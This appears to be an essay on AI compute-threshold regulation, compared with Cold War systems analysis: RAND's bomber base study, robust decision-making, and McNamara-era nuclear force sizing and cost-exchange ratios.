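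The other usual reply to Hooker is to update the threshold, but the two complaints require updates in opposite directions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes raising the threshold over time so that it always covers a small number of frontier systems. That makes sense if the main danger comes from models more capable than any before them, whose abilities nobody has yet seen. But if the danger is a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training methods improve, because the ability is just as dangerous when a model needs less compute to acquire it.

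The July text of the FRONTIER Act mixes up these two aims. It directs the Commerce Department to set the threshold so that it covers the models whose developers' activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. But the department may only raise the threshold. If better algorithms made a dangerous ability possible with a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, officials could not lower the threshold to cover such runs, even though the text requires them to review it at least every two years.

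### Testing models, or regulating companies

Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does. A tester can ask a model to find flaws in software or plan an experiment, and see how well it does. But the model has to exist first, so the test comes too late to inform the decision about whether to train it. A poor score may also mean only that the tester did not try hard enough or give the model the right tools. And someone still has to choose which models to test, which is what training compute was used for.

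Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. If a new method achieves with one operation what used to take four, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶. This would correct for the drift in principle, but a regulator would have to estimate the factor of four, probably from the developer's own experiments. The measure would then lose the main advantage of raw compute, which is that anyone with the records can count it.

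Rules based on the company avoid some of these difficulties. A developer's revenue and spending appear in its accounts, and spending reflects research on algorithms and reinforcement learning as well as the final training run. But revenue alone is a poor test. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* criticises an earlier federal draft under which a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would have had no obligations, and gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which had raised more than $3 billion.

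The FRONTIER Act supplements training compute with measures of revenue and spending. Any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold has basic duties, whatever its revenue. To count as "large", a developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For "very large" developers, those figures rise to $5 billion and $10 billion, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies would qualify. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would go further by combining computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending.

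These combinations usefully match the burden to what a company can afford, but they do less to identify dangerous models. In the FRONTIER Act, the financial tests apply only to a company that has already crossed the compute threshold. A company that spent $10 billion but kept every model below 10²⁶ would have no duties as a frontier developer. The spending total also includes money for security and evaluation, so a company near the limit moves closer to the heavier duties when it spends more on safety. A rule based on spending alone would cover the $10 billion developer but miss a small firm that distilled a capable model cheaply.

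### How far the comparison with the bomber study goes

Training compute has some of the same faults as Paxson's measure, damage per dollar. Analysts could calculate both, but each was useful only under conditions that soon changed. Paxson's ranking depended on a tight budget and a small stockpile of bombs, while a compute threshold depends on a stable relation between training compute and capability. Better algorithms, distillation and the use of more compute at inference all change that relation.

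But Paxson used his ratio to choose the aircraft, while regulators have mostly used compute to choose which models to examine, and a crude measure can do that tolerably well. The two uses would become more alike if crossing a compute threshold had heavier consequences. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a federal AI centre could require companies to keep to limits on the growth of capabilities or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". If officials limited training compute in this way, they would be using it to decide what companies may build, and errors in the proxy would matter much more.

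AI developers can also adapt to the measure, which aircraft makers had no chance to do with Paxson's. A company can plan a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the legal threshold, and put the rest of its effort into distillation or inference. More burdensome duties give companies more reason to do this, and as they do, compute becomes a worse indicator of capability near the threshold.

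Regulators, however, can check their proxy in a way that Paxson's team could not. Each year they could test a sample of models below the threshold and compare the results with those from models above it. If several of the smaller models showed the abilities the law was meant to catch, that would be good evidence that the threshold was too high.

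## Comparing options under uncertainty: the bomber base study

In the early 1950s, RAND researchers had to advise the Air Force on where to base its bombers without knowing how many bombs the Soviet Union would have or how it would use them.

Air Force headquarters asked for advice in 1951, and a team under Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, answered in 1953. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, followed in April 1954. The team took the bombers planned for 1956 to 1961 as given and asked only where to base them. Most were medium-range B-47s, of which the Air Force expected to have about 1,600. After Paxson's failure, RAND's economists had recommended studying smaller problems like this one.

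Under the existing plan, most of the bombers would spend peacetime on about thirty bases in the United States. Once a war began, nearly all the medium bombers would move to Britain, French Morocco and other places near the Soviet Union and fight from there. The plan dated from a time when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs.

### Four distances

The team began with four distances that depend on where a base is, the first of which is the distance to the targets. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but Soviet industry was 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the American bases. Tanker aircraft could make up the difference, though each additional tanker extended the range by less than the one before. Compared with a B-47 flying within its own range, a B-47 with tankers cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles, five times as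 much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200. Landing to refuel on the way was much cheaper, because building and running a refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers.

The second distance is to the best points for entering Soviet airspace. The shortest routes from the United States all entered from the north, where the defenders could concentrate their fighters. Bombers that refuelled overseas could also come from the south and make more use of darkness. The third distance is to the source of supplies. It favoured bases at home, because keeping a wing permanently overseas raised its peacetime cost by more than half.

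The fourth distance is from the base to the places from which the enemy can attack it. The team estimated that a mass attack with 120 bombs on bases in the United States in 1956 could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if warning came too late. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of the aircraft away, and the loss would be under 20 per cent. But many bases were too close to the edge of the radar network to get that warning. Overseas, evacuation was generally not feasible, because warning times were very short and five-sixths of the bases lay within a hundred miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor.

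The Air Force could protect the overseas bases better with more radar, more interceptors, shelters and wider spacing between parked aircraft. These measures added 30 per cent to the cost of each bomber bought but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 per cent. The cost per survivor is the cost per bomber divided by the fraction that survives, so that fraction must have doubled (1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65). An air force that counted only the bombers it owned would have seen the defences as a waste of money.

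### A war in which both sides attack

The team compared four systems. In two of them, the bombers fought from overseas bases, either close to the Soviet Union or farther back. In the other two, the bombers were based in the United States and refuelled either entirely in the air or mainly at overseas bases, where they would land for only a few hours.

For each system, the team worked through a campaign against Soviet industry in the first two months of a war. The Soviet Union struck first, and the two sides then took turns. Soviet planners could use their bombs in whatever way did the most damage to the system they faced, and American planners chose their best routes and attack size. The team counted the bombers lost in the air and on the ground, added enough reserves to finish the campaign, and totalled the cost of aircraft, bases and defences over three years. The table gives the cost for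 the B-47 in billions of dollars, excluding what the Air Force already owned.

| System | 30 Soviet bombs | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, refuelling overseas on the ground | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| Bases close to the Soviet Union, with better defences | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |
| US bases, refuelling only in the air | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 |

Refuelling on the ground was cheapest at every level of attack. The main weakness of the overseas bases was the number of aircraft they would lose on the ground. To replace those losses, the Air Force would need 580 spare B-47s against thirty bombs and about 3,000 against the heaviest attack, compared with 40 and 913 for the ground-refuelled system. For the heaviest attack, the team also assumed that the Soviet Union could strike overseas bases twice for every American strike, so the final column is less favourable to those bases than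 the other columns are.

The compromise of moving the overseas bases farther back gave the worst result. A system confined to Labrador and Newfoundland cost $50.5 billion against the lightest attack and $73.6 billion against 120 bombs. The bombers still needed many tankers, and the bases were still outside the radar network that made evacuation possible. Vulnerability fell sharply once the bases were well inside American radar coverage, rather than steadily with distance.

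The report's most striking figure is that a campaign with air refuelling cost 320 per cent as much as one with ground refuelling. The team calculated this before it added Soviet attacks on the bases. It also assumed that the air-refuelled bombers flew fairly direct routes, although it found that they did better on longer routes around the defences. The final comparison's ratio of about two to one is a fairer summary of the result.

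### Choosing when the assumptions may be wrong

Competent analysts disagreed by a factor of ten about how many bombers the Soviet defences would shoot down. The team therefore ignored small differences in cost and looked for ones large enough to remain despite any likely error. To find them, it used sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions, one at a time or together, to see whether the ranking of the options changes. The same option ranks first throughout the table, but second place depends on the number of bombs. Overseas bases are clearly better than air refuelling against 30 bombs but have no advantage against 120.

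The table assumes that planners know the size of the attack in advance and buy the right reserves. Wohlstetter and colleagues also tested what would happen if planners guessed wrong. They gave each system $40 billion and designed it for a moderate Soviet threat. If the threat was as expected, the ground-refuelled force could destroy 501 targets, the overseas force 165 and the air-refuelled force 88. If the threat was greater, the figures fell to about 265, 67 and 13. The air-refuelled force lost the largest share of its capacity because its planners had bought only the tankers they expected to need, to save money, so it could not respond with larger attacks. The target lists had only 100 or 250 aiming points, so the larger figures show spare capacity rather than a realistic plan.

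The study also tested the loss of the overseas refuelling bases, which might happen if allies withdrew permission to use them. If every base was lost, the ground-refuelled force could still destroy 206 targets by flying one-way missions and heading for the nearest neutral country. This was more than the air-refuelled force destroyed under normal conditions, though the Air Force would have lost its bombers.

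The team also tested its favoured option, ground refuelling, with a fortiori analysis, in which the analyst sets the assumptions against an option and checks whether it still wins. The team assumed that repeated air refuelling would work and cause no losses, although both were doubtful. It left out much of the indirect damage from attacks on overseas bases, such as lost fuel and delayed missions. It also assumed that bombers based overseas could fly twice as often as those based at home. Ground refuelling still came out ahead under these assumptions.

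In *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957), Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann, also at RAND, turned this practice into general advice. They wrote that analysts presenting a recommendation should "bend over backwards to hurt our system and to help the alternative system". If the recommendation still holds, opponents can accept it while keeping their own assumptions. If it doesn't, the analyst can find the values at which the two options perform equally well (a break-even analysis) and ask whether those values are believable.

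They illustrated the method with an invented air force that has $60 million to spend on protection. It can buy shelters for its airfields or more area defence, meaning weapons that attack enemy bombers on their way in. They calculated the share that would survive three sizes of attack:

| Enemy attack | Shelters | Area defence |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 66% | 68% |
| Medium | 38% | 32% |
| Large | 24% | 8% |

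A planner who plans only for the small attack they expect will choose area defence. But area defence beats shelters by only two percentage points if the attack is small, and does worse by sixteen if it is large. If those are the only two possibilities, shelters save more on average whenever the chance of a large attack is above one in nine. People who disagree about whether that chance is 20 or 60 per cent can therefore agree on what to buy.

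Bomber bases were an easier case because the team could do better in the unlikely circumstances without doing worse in the likely ones. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that analysts should try to create such cases by inventing strong, flexible options instead of only judging the ones they are given. Ground refuelling came from noticing that bases are used both to house bombers and to extend their range, and that only extending their range requires a base near the enemy. The Air Force already planned to operate its heavy bombers roughly this way, so the team's contribution was to extend the idea to the much larger medium bomber force.

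These techniques are persuasive, but the analyst still decides which assumptions to vary and which points to concede. The base study considered only the planned bombers, and nearly all the campaigns it analyzed in detail were against industry. The team acknowledged that bases closer to the front had advantages for attacks meant to slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe. The study also never varied how willing Soviet leaders were to start a nuclear war. Their willingness did not affect which base system was best, but it greatly affected how urgently the Air Force needed one.

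### Counting the bombers that survive

The study's most lasting contribution was to shift planners' attention from the size of a bomber force before an attack to what would be left afterwards, which matters more if the force is meant to deter the attack. Strategists came to call a force that can survive an attack and retaliate a second-strike force. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), an internal paper written two months before the full report appeared, argued that a vulnerable force was worse than useless. If whoever strikes first can disarm the other side, both have a reason to attack early, so a large unprotected force could invite the attack it was supposed to prevent.

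The same paper showed that the base study's advice would not last. Evacuation depended on warning, and radar would give perhaps three minutes' notice of a ballistic missile, which "would barely permit even prayer". About 150 Soviet missiles could probably destroy more than 80 per cent of the bombers, even if the Air Force followed all of RAND's earlier advice.

The authors proposed underground shelters, which the base study had found inadequate as the main protection for bombers. The reason for the change was accuracy. Suppose a bomb destroys anything within a radius R, and half of all bombs fall within a distance C of the target. The chance of destroying a small target is then approximately:

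1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

A half-megaton bomb could wreck an unsheltered aircraft from about 17,400 feet away (R). The missile's median miss distance (C) was three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet, so its chance of destroying the aircraft was a little under a half. A concrete shelter reduced R to about 3,600 feet and the chance to about 3 per cent. But for a piloted bomber with a C of 4,000 feet, a figure used in the base study, the same formula gives a 43 per cent chance of destroying a sheltered aircraft. Shelters protected aircraft from the missile because it was inaccurate, and would stop doing so if its accuracy improved enough. Wohlstetter and Hoffman therefore wanted a mixture of defences.

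RAND's second major report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back* (R-290, 1956), developed these ideas. It described the goal of matching the Soviet Union plane for plane as "irrelevant to the problem of deterrence" in the strict sense. It recommended some fifty measures, including wider radar coverage, faster take-off, spare airfields and shelters, which together would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. RAND took no position on how many bombers the country needed, but found that at every force size it studied, spending this 5 per cent on protection was vital to keeping a significant part of the force after an attack.

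The report also criticised official war games in which the Soviet Union devastated the United States but the bombers still retaliated. This reassuring result came largely from the games' assumptions. The organisers had usually fixed the amount of warning in advance, and the simulated attackers flew into the strongest defences instead of going around them.

### How much the study changed

By early 1954 the Air Force was planning to keep some medium bombers at home and refuel them overseas, in line with the study's recommendation. RAND had given many briefings on its findings by then, so the study may well have influenced these plans. But Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the change to the growing Soviet stockpile, and several other studies, some of them by the Air Force, were finding the same weakness. In 1956 RAND still judged the bombers dangerously exposed. Plans existed to address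 most of the problems, but none went far enough.

The Air Force later relied heavily on air refuelling, which the study had found too expensive. It bought more than seven hundred KC-135 jet tankers, which began to enter service in 1957, and used them to refuel its B-52s on long missions. This does not prove the cost comparison wrong, because the study had priced older, propeller-driven tankers, and the penalty for air refuelling was smaller for the B-52, at 70 to 78 per cent, than for the B-47. Tankers also made the force less dependent on foreign governments, an advantage that the study treated mainly as insurance. But the study's recommendation, which depended little on the number of Soviet bombs, turned out to depend more on changes in American aircraft.

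The other main measure, getting bombers off the ground quickly, lasted better. By 1960 the Air Force kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes.

The estimates of Soviet forces were less reliable. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build far more intercontinental bombers than it did, and a similar error about missiles soon led to fears of a "missile gap". The bomber error probably mattered little for the choice between base systems, since ground refuelling was the better choice even against an attack with thirty bombs, but it did make the danger seem more urgent. The team accepted that overseas bases would look better if Soviet forces proved much smaller than expected.

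The study's greatest strength is that it improved the question. A presidential commission had already endorsed the aim of being able to retaliate after an attack in its 1948 report. RAND's researchers added a way to check whether a planned force met that aim, by calculating how much of it would survive. There is some evidence that officials accepted this standard. The 1956 report quotes the Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, as saying that the force must be able to respond with devastating power even after a sudden atomic attack.

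### Robust decision-making

RAND researchers later developed the same approach into a method called robust decision-making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts use a computer model to test each of several policies under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for what the failures have in common. A policy might fail, for example, only when growth is slow and costs are high. They can then change the policy to cope with those conditions, or ask decision-makers whether the conditions are likely enough to worry about.

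The base study did much of this with three levels of attack and a handful of other variations. Computers can test many more cases, which helps when failure depends on an unusual combination nobody would have thought to try. But a policy's success in 9,000 of 10,000 simulated futures should not be read as a 90 per cent chance of success, because the analyst chose the range of each assumption and how often to sample each part of it. The futures also usually come from the same model, so they share its omissions.

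*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma 2025) applies the method to AI policy, studying how governments could manage automation to keep the economy growing while limiting inequality. It covers thousands of possible futures, which suits a subject where economists disagree about both the speed of automation and its effects on wages. Such work seems rarer on the dangers of AI. *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports seeing many probabilistic forecasts of AI timelines and catastrophic risks but no computational modelling of this exploratory kind.

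Some AI policies would be fairly easy to examine in this way. Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund a permanent team of model testers. Its analysts could assume, as a sceptic might, that AI progress will slow and that most tests will find nothing, and then calculate whether the team would still be worth its cost. If it would, the government could hire the testers without first settling the argument about timelines. A policy such as a limit on training would be harder to examine this way, because its costs and benefits both depend heavily on how fast AI would otherwise advance.

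## Sizing nuclear forces against an opponent who responds

Planners could use RAND's studies of bomber bases to check how much of a force would survive an attack, but not to decide how large the force should be. Robert McNamara had to make that decision as Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, when the Air Force wanted thousands of missiles. His analysts worked on two aims. One was "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy the Soviet Union. The other was "damage limiting", reducing the number of Americans who would die in a nuclear war.

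### Assured destruction

In November 1962 McNamara told President Kennedy that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter Soviet leaders. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing 25 per cent of the population and destroying more than two-thirds of industry would be enough. Once American forces could do this with high confidence, he would accept a further increase in those forces only if it helped to limit damage to the United States.

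*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, quotes this memorandum and reproduces a table that McNamara presented about two years later. The table shows what one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities and were aimed to kill as many people as possible. It assumes that the Soviet population had little protection from fallout and leaves out the fires the explosions would start. The last two columns below, calculated from the others, show what each doubling of the attack adds.

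| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Industry destroyed | Added deaths | Added industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million (11%) | 50% | | |
| 200 | 46 million (19%) | 65% | 21 million | 15 points |
| 400 | 68 million (28%) | 74% | 22 million | 9 points |
| 800 | 94 million (39%) | 77% | 26 million | 3 points |
| 1,600 | 118 million (49%) | 80% | 24 million | 3 points |

Alain Enthoven and his Pentagon colleague Wayne Smith published similar estimates in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* According to a State Department summary, they estimated that 100 warheads would kill 15 per cent of the population and destroy 59 per cent of industry, and that 200 would kill 21 per cent and destroy 72 per cent.

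McNamara's critics and admirers both came to describe a "knee" in the curve at 400 warheads, beyond which more weapons add little. That is true of industrial damage but not really of deaths, which rise by more than 20 million with every doubling. McNamara said that going from 400 warheads to 800 would increase the share of the population killed by "only about ten percentage points", which is 26 million people. Each additional warhead does kill fewer people than the one before, because the attacker runs out of large cities. Beyond about 850 warheads, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. But a curve that rises by about the same amount with each doubling has no natural stopping point, so McNamara could stop at 400 only because he had already decided that killing about a quarter of the population was enough.

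For weapons of other sizes, the analysts counted "equivalent megatons". The area that a blast destroys grows more slowly than the explosive yield, so they used:

equivalent megatons = number of warheads × (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

A warhead of 0.1 megatons therefore counts as 0.22, and ten of them do about twice as much damage as a single one-megaton warhead.

Assured destruction appealed to planners partly because the number of weapons it required was fairly stable. Cities cannot move, so the set of targets is "more or less a constant" (Leitenberg 2026, *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*). But an air force that aims to destroy enemy missiles needs more weapons each time the enemy builds more missiles.

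Soviet leaders could still change the requirement by protecting their people. In McNamara's table, a nationwide programme of fallout shelters reduces the deaths caused by 400 warheads to 51 million. Interpolating between his figures gives about 700 warheads to bring the total back to 68 million. Soviet leaders could also evacuate the cities. In 1979 a Pentagon contractor studied how the United States might find and attack the evacuees, and warned that this could divert weapons from industrial targets. The number of deaths was originally a rough proxy for what would deter Soviet leaders, but the study treated maintaining that number as a goal in itself.

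### A thousand missiles

Many of the missiles a country buys will never reach a target, because some will fail and the enemy will destroy others on the ground. McNamara's staff therefore estimated how much damage different numbers of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based missile, would add to what the rest of the force could do in 1969. Kermit Gordon, the government's budget director, who wanted to slow the programme down, attached the results to *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (Gordon, 1963).

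| Minuteman missiles | Expected conditions: deaths, industry | Pessimistic conditions: deaths, industry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 57% | 17%, 30% |
| 950 | 69%, 82% | 29%, 50% |
| 1,000 | 70%, 87% | 30%, 51% |
| 1,200 | 71%, 89% | 32%, 53% |
| 1,400 | 72%, 90% | 33%, 54% |

By then McNamara's standard was destroying 30 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry. Submarines and bombers could meet it without any Minuteman missiles under expected conditions, and a thousand missiles met it almost exactly under pessimistic ones. McNamara was planning to buy 1,200, already down from 1,300. Gordon proposed keeping the final force the same size but building it more slowly, with 100 fewer missiles in 1966 than planned. Together with related delays, this would cut the 1965 budget request by $571 million. He expected three objections: that Soviet forces were uncertain, that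 the military chiefs (apart from the Air Force, which wanted more) had already agreed to McNamara's numbers, and that Congress and the public might not accept a budget with no further build-up.

McNamara eventually settled on 1,000. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that McNamara had picked a number large enough to satisfy Congress and could not have shown that the country's strategy required it. Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) quotes Bundy on this and also reports his recollection that the Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

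McNamara may also have chosen the standard to suit the force. On the pessimistic estimates, even a force that included 1,400 Minutemen would have destroyed only 54 per cent of industry, short of the two-thirds that his 1962 test required. Lowering the requirement to 50 per cent allowed a force with about a thousand Minutemen to pass. But at about the same time he raised the requirement for deaths from 25 to 30 per cent, and he later lowered it to between 20 and 25. So the evidence that he deliberately fitted the standard to the force is suggestive at best. Enthoven and Smith openly described the standard as a judgement by McNamara that the President and Congress had accepted.

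The calculation was much better for ruling out very large forces than for choosing among moderate ones. Going from 1,000 missiles to 1,400 added three percentage points to each kind of damage in the pessimistic case, and less than that to deaths in the expected case. These small gains made it hard to argue that deterrence required several thousand missiles. The analysis also improved the question officials asked, because they now had to consider what another hundred missiles would add. But it would have supported a smaller force just as well. In his September 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that the US weapons on alert alone numbered more than 2,200, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

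### The damage-limiting study

Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, led the main analysis of the other aim. He worked for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Early in 1964 Kent and a few officers produced a trial version, using mostly invented data. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) that Brown showed their charts to McNamara, who ordered a full study with contributions from all the services and the civil defence office. Brown's office reported the results that September in *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces of the U.S.* (1964).

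The team asked what share of Americans would survive if the Soviet Union spent a given sum on killing them and the United States spent another sum on protecting them. They considered fallout shelters, defences against missiles and bombers, ships and aircraft that hunt submarines, and American missiles that could destroy Soviet weapons before launch. The armed services estimated what each would cost and how well it would work in the 1970s. The team combined these estimates with projections of where Americans would live in 1970, and priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them. They measured attacks in kilopounds, or thousands of pounds of missile payload, because the total payload largely determines the damage, however the attacker divides it among warheads.

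For each kind of protection, the team worked out the cost of cancelling the effect of one more kilopound, then divided the budget so that this cost was the same for every kind. If cancelling a kilopound cost $10 million by hunting submarines and $20 million by missile defence, moving money from missile defence to submarine hunting would save more lives. Once the costs were equal, moving money could no longer help.

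Fallout shelters were by far the best value. Places for 240 million people would cost $5.2 billion and save 40 to 60 million lives in a very wide range of attacks. Returns fell quickly after that. Cancelling another kilopound with missile and bomber defences around cities cost $3.6 million if the goal was for half the population to survive, $9.5 million if it was 70 per cent, and $67 million if it was 90 per cent.

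Kent puts the cost of saving 70 per cent of Americans against a $37 billion Soviet force at $28 billion, though a table in the study lists $31.4 billion. His $28 billion included $12.8 billion for missile defence, about $6 billion for offensive missiles, $5.2 billion for shelters, $3 billion for bomber defence and $1 billion for hunting submarines. The total was more reliable than how the team divided it. For example, a 50 per cent change in the cost of interceptor aircraft or anti-aircraft missiles could move all the bomber defence money from one to the other, but changed their combined cost by less than 20 per cent.

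Diminishing returns also caused a quarrel over how many American missiles to aim at each Soviet silo. Kent assumed that a missile had a 60 per cent chance of destroying its silo. A second missile aimed at the same silo would add 24 percentage points (60 per cent of the remaining 40). An Air Force general on the study insisted that the chance was 90 per cent and that each silo needed two missiles. But at 90 per cent the second missile adds only nine points, which undermined his case for buying more. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, called a meeting to decide whether Kent was betraying the service and threatened to demote him, but Kent explained the arithmetic and kept his rank.

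### The cost-exchange ratio

The study's most influential result was the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel the effect of each dollar the other side spends. Against the $37 billion force, the United States would have to spend 40 cents per Soviet dollar for half its population to survive, 80 cents for 70 per cent, and $1.40 for 85 per cent. The summary was fairly optimistic and concluded that the country could maintain "a significant potential to limit damage" at reasonable cost.

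These ratios are averages over the whole Soviet force. A Soviet planner deciding whether to respond to American defences would care more about the effect of the next dollar, which one can calculate from the study's cost table. Suppose the United States has built the best defences against the $37 billion force, and the Soviet Union then spends $12 billion more on land-based missiles.

| | US cost for 70% to survive | US cost for 85% to survive |
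|---|---|---|
| Soviet force of $37 billion | $31.4 billion | $51.6 billion |
| With $12 billion of extra missiles | $47.4 billion | $77.0 billion |
| Increase | $16.0 billion | $25.4 billion |
| Increase per extra Soviet dollar | $1.33 | $2.12 |

At the 70 per cent level, a defence that seemed to cost less than the attack costs a third more once the opponent responds. The cost also depends on the type of response. If the Soviet Union had instead expanded a $21 billion force to $37 billion by adding submarines and bombers as well as missiles, each extra dollar it spent would have cost the United States only 92 cents, because the planned defences worked better against submarines and bombers.

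Kent's team allowed for some Soviet responses. The team assumed that the attackers knew where all the defences were and chose the targets that would cause the most deaths. Against a defended city, the attackers replaced a missile's single large warhead with five smaller ones and 22 decoys. But the team fixed the mix of Soviet missiles, submarines and bombers in each case, so Soviet planners could not shift their spending to the weapons that American defences handled worst.

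The ratios also assumed that the United States attacked first. American missiles hit Soviet silos that were still full, and only about 22 per cent of the payload on Soviet land-based missiles survived to strike back. The team did examine a Soviet first strike aimed entirely at cities. Against a $49 billion Soviet force, $54.5 billion of American spending would save 80 per cent of the population if the United States struck first but only 56 per cent if the Soviet Union did, a difference of about 50 million people. The ratio of 0.8 was therefore a badly misleading guide to surviving a surprise attack.

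Kent wrote in 2008 that even the published ratios were too favourable, and that McNamara saw corrected charts with a ratio of about two to one at 70 per cent survival and probably six to one at 90. He blamed the official exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the study's stated use of American prices for Soviet weapons. The study contains ratios of 2.0 and 5.9, but for the reverse problem, in which the Soviet Union tries to protect itself from American forces. Kent may have confused the two after more than forty years, or the corrected charts may be lost. Either way, the published costs show that adding missiles was cheaper than defending against them.

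### From the ratio to a treaty

According to Kent, McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose such a race and should avoid it. He also expected critics to point out that if 70 per cent survived, about 60 million people would be dead. He suggested negotiating a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nationwide defences, which might lead to limits on offensive weapons. Kent adds that limiting damage disappeared from McNamara's list of strategic objectives that year.

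The change was incomplete, since McNamara's memorandum of November 1965, *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, still proposed $184 million for civil defence in the coming year. The study's most robust finding was that shelters would save lives on almost any assumption, but the government never built the full set. The cost-exchange ratio had more influence on policy, even though it varied with the level of protection, the Soviet mix of weapons and who struck first.

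Later work in Enthoven's office supported the same conclusion, finding that a nuclear war would kill very large numbers of people in both countries whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or about 50. In June 1967 President Johnson and McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defence, but he refused. That September McNamara argued publicly against a large defence aimed at Soviet missiles, but in the same speech he announced a small one aimed at China's. The Senate fought fiercely over a revised version in 1969. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a critic of McNamara's policy, had by then added "mutual" to "assured destruction" to make the acronym MAD, according to Air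 & Space Forces Magazine.

Kent's study plausibly contributed to the treaty. Both rest on the same reasoning, and Harold Brown, for whom Kent did the work, later helped negotiate the treaty for the United States. But the account of McNamara's reaction comes from Kent himself, and scientists outside the Pentagon were making similar arguments in 1964. The study also cannot explain why Soviet leaders changed their minds.

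### Did the two sides respond to each other?

In the 1967 speech McNamara said that an "action-reaction phenomenon" drove the arms race, in which each side built more weapons in response to those the other had or might build. The cost-exchange ratio depends on a similar idea, because the Soviet Union's ability to overcome a defence cheaply matters only if Soviet leaders would choose to do so.

American planners certainly reacted this way. Kent's team calculated that the United States could cancel every $10 million of Soviet missile defence with about $7 million of new submarine missiles. In the mid-1960s intelligence analysts suspected that about forty sites around Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, were missile defences, and war planners assigned 200 warheads to destroy them. When three Pentagon analysts called this number ridiculous, Kent defended it with a simple model of an attack by 1,000 warheads.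 If each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of success, the highest intelligence estimate, 694 warheads would reach targets elsewhere when 200 were aimed at the Tallinn sites, compared with 520 when none were.

Kent argued that planners should prepare for the worst case. But if an interceptor had only a 20 per cent chance of success, the bottom of the range, then by his formula planners should leave the sites alone. About 800 warheads would get through if they used 200 to attack the sites, and 880 if they did not. The sites turned out to be defences against aircraft, so the Americans had reacted to a missile defence that the Soviet Union had not built.

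Albert Wohlstetter, who had led the bomber base study, attacked the idea of an action-reaction spiral in two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He showed that American spending on strategic weapons, adjusted for inflation, had fallen well below its earlier peak, as had the total explosive power of the arsenal. He also found that American officials in the 1960s had usually predicted too few Soviet missiles. These findings do not fit the claim that the United States kept exaggerating the threat and building more in response. The Soviet Union also kept adding land-based missiles after the United States stopped, passing the American total around 1970 and going on to build about 1,600. Brown, by then Secretary of Defense, complained in 1979 that the Soviet Union kept building whether the United States built or cut.

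Wohlstetter's evidence against a simple spiral in spending is strong, but his measures did not capture the growth in the number of warheads. In 1970 the United States began replacing many of its single-warhead Minutemen with Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that could each hit a different target. *Recommended FY67-71 SRF* had already included the new missile in 1965, while keeping the total at 1,000 missiles. Three warheads of 0.17 megatons, the yield of the first version, come to 0.92 equivalent megatons, slightly less than a one-megaton warhead. The measure McNamara used for assured destruction therefore barely changed, but each missile could now threaten three Soviet silos instead of one. Kent's team had recognised that large missiles with several warheads would be "a serious counterforce threat", meaning a threat to the other side's weapons. They left such missiles out of the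 calculations, partly because they had no data on how to defend missile sites.

Officials had justified multiple warheads largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. If that had been the only reason, the 1972 treaty should have removed the need for them, but the United States kept deploying them and the Soviet Union soon followed. The number needed for deterrence had never been the main constraint on arsenal size. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists official estimates of what would deter or destroy the Soviet Union. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, thought 232 warheads would destroy it, and in 1964 McNamara's figure was 400 equivalent megatons. The two countries produced more than 100,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War, by Arms Control Wonk's count.

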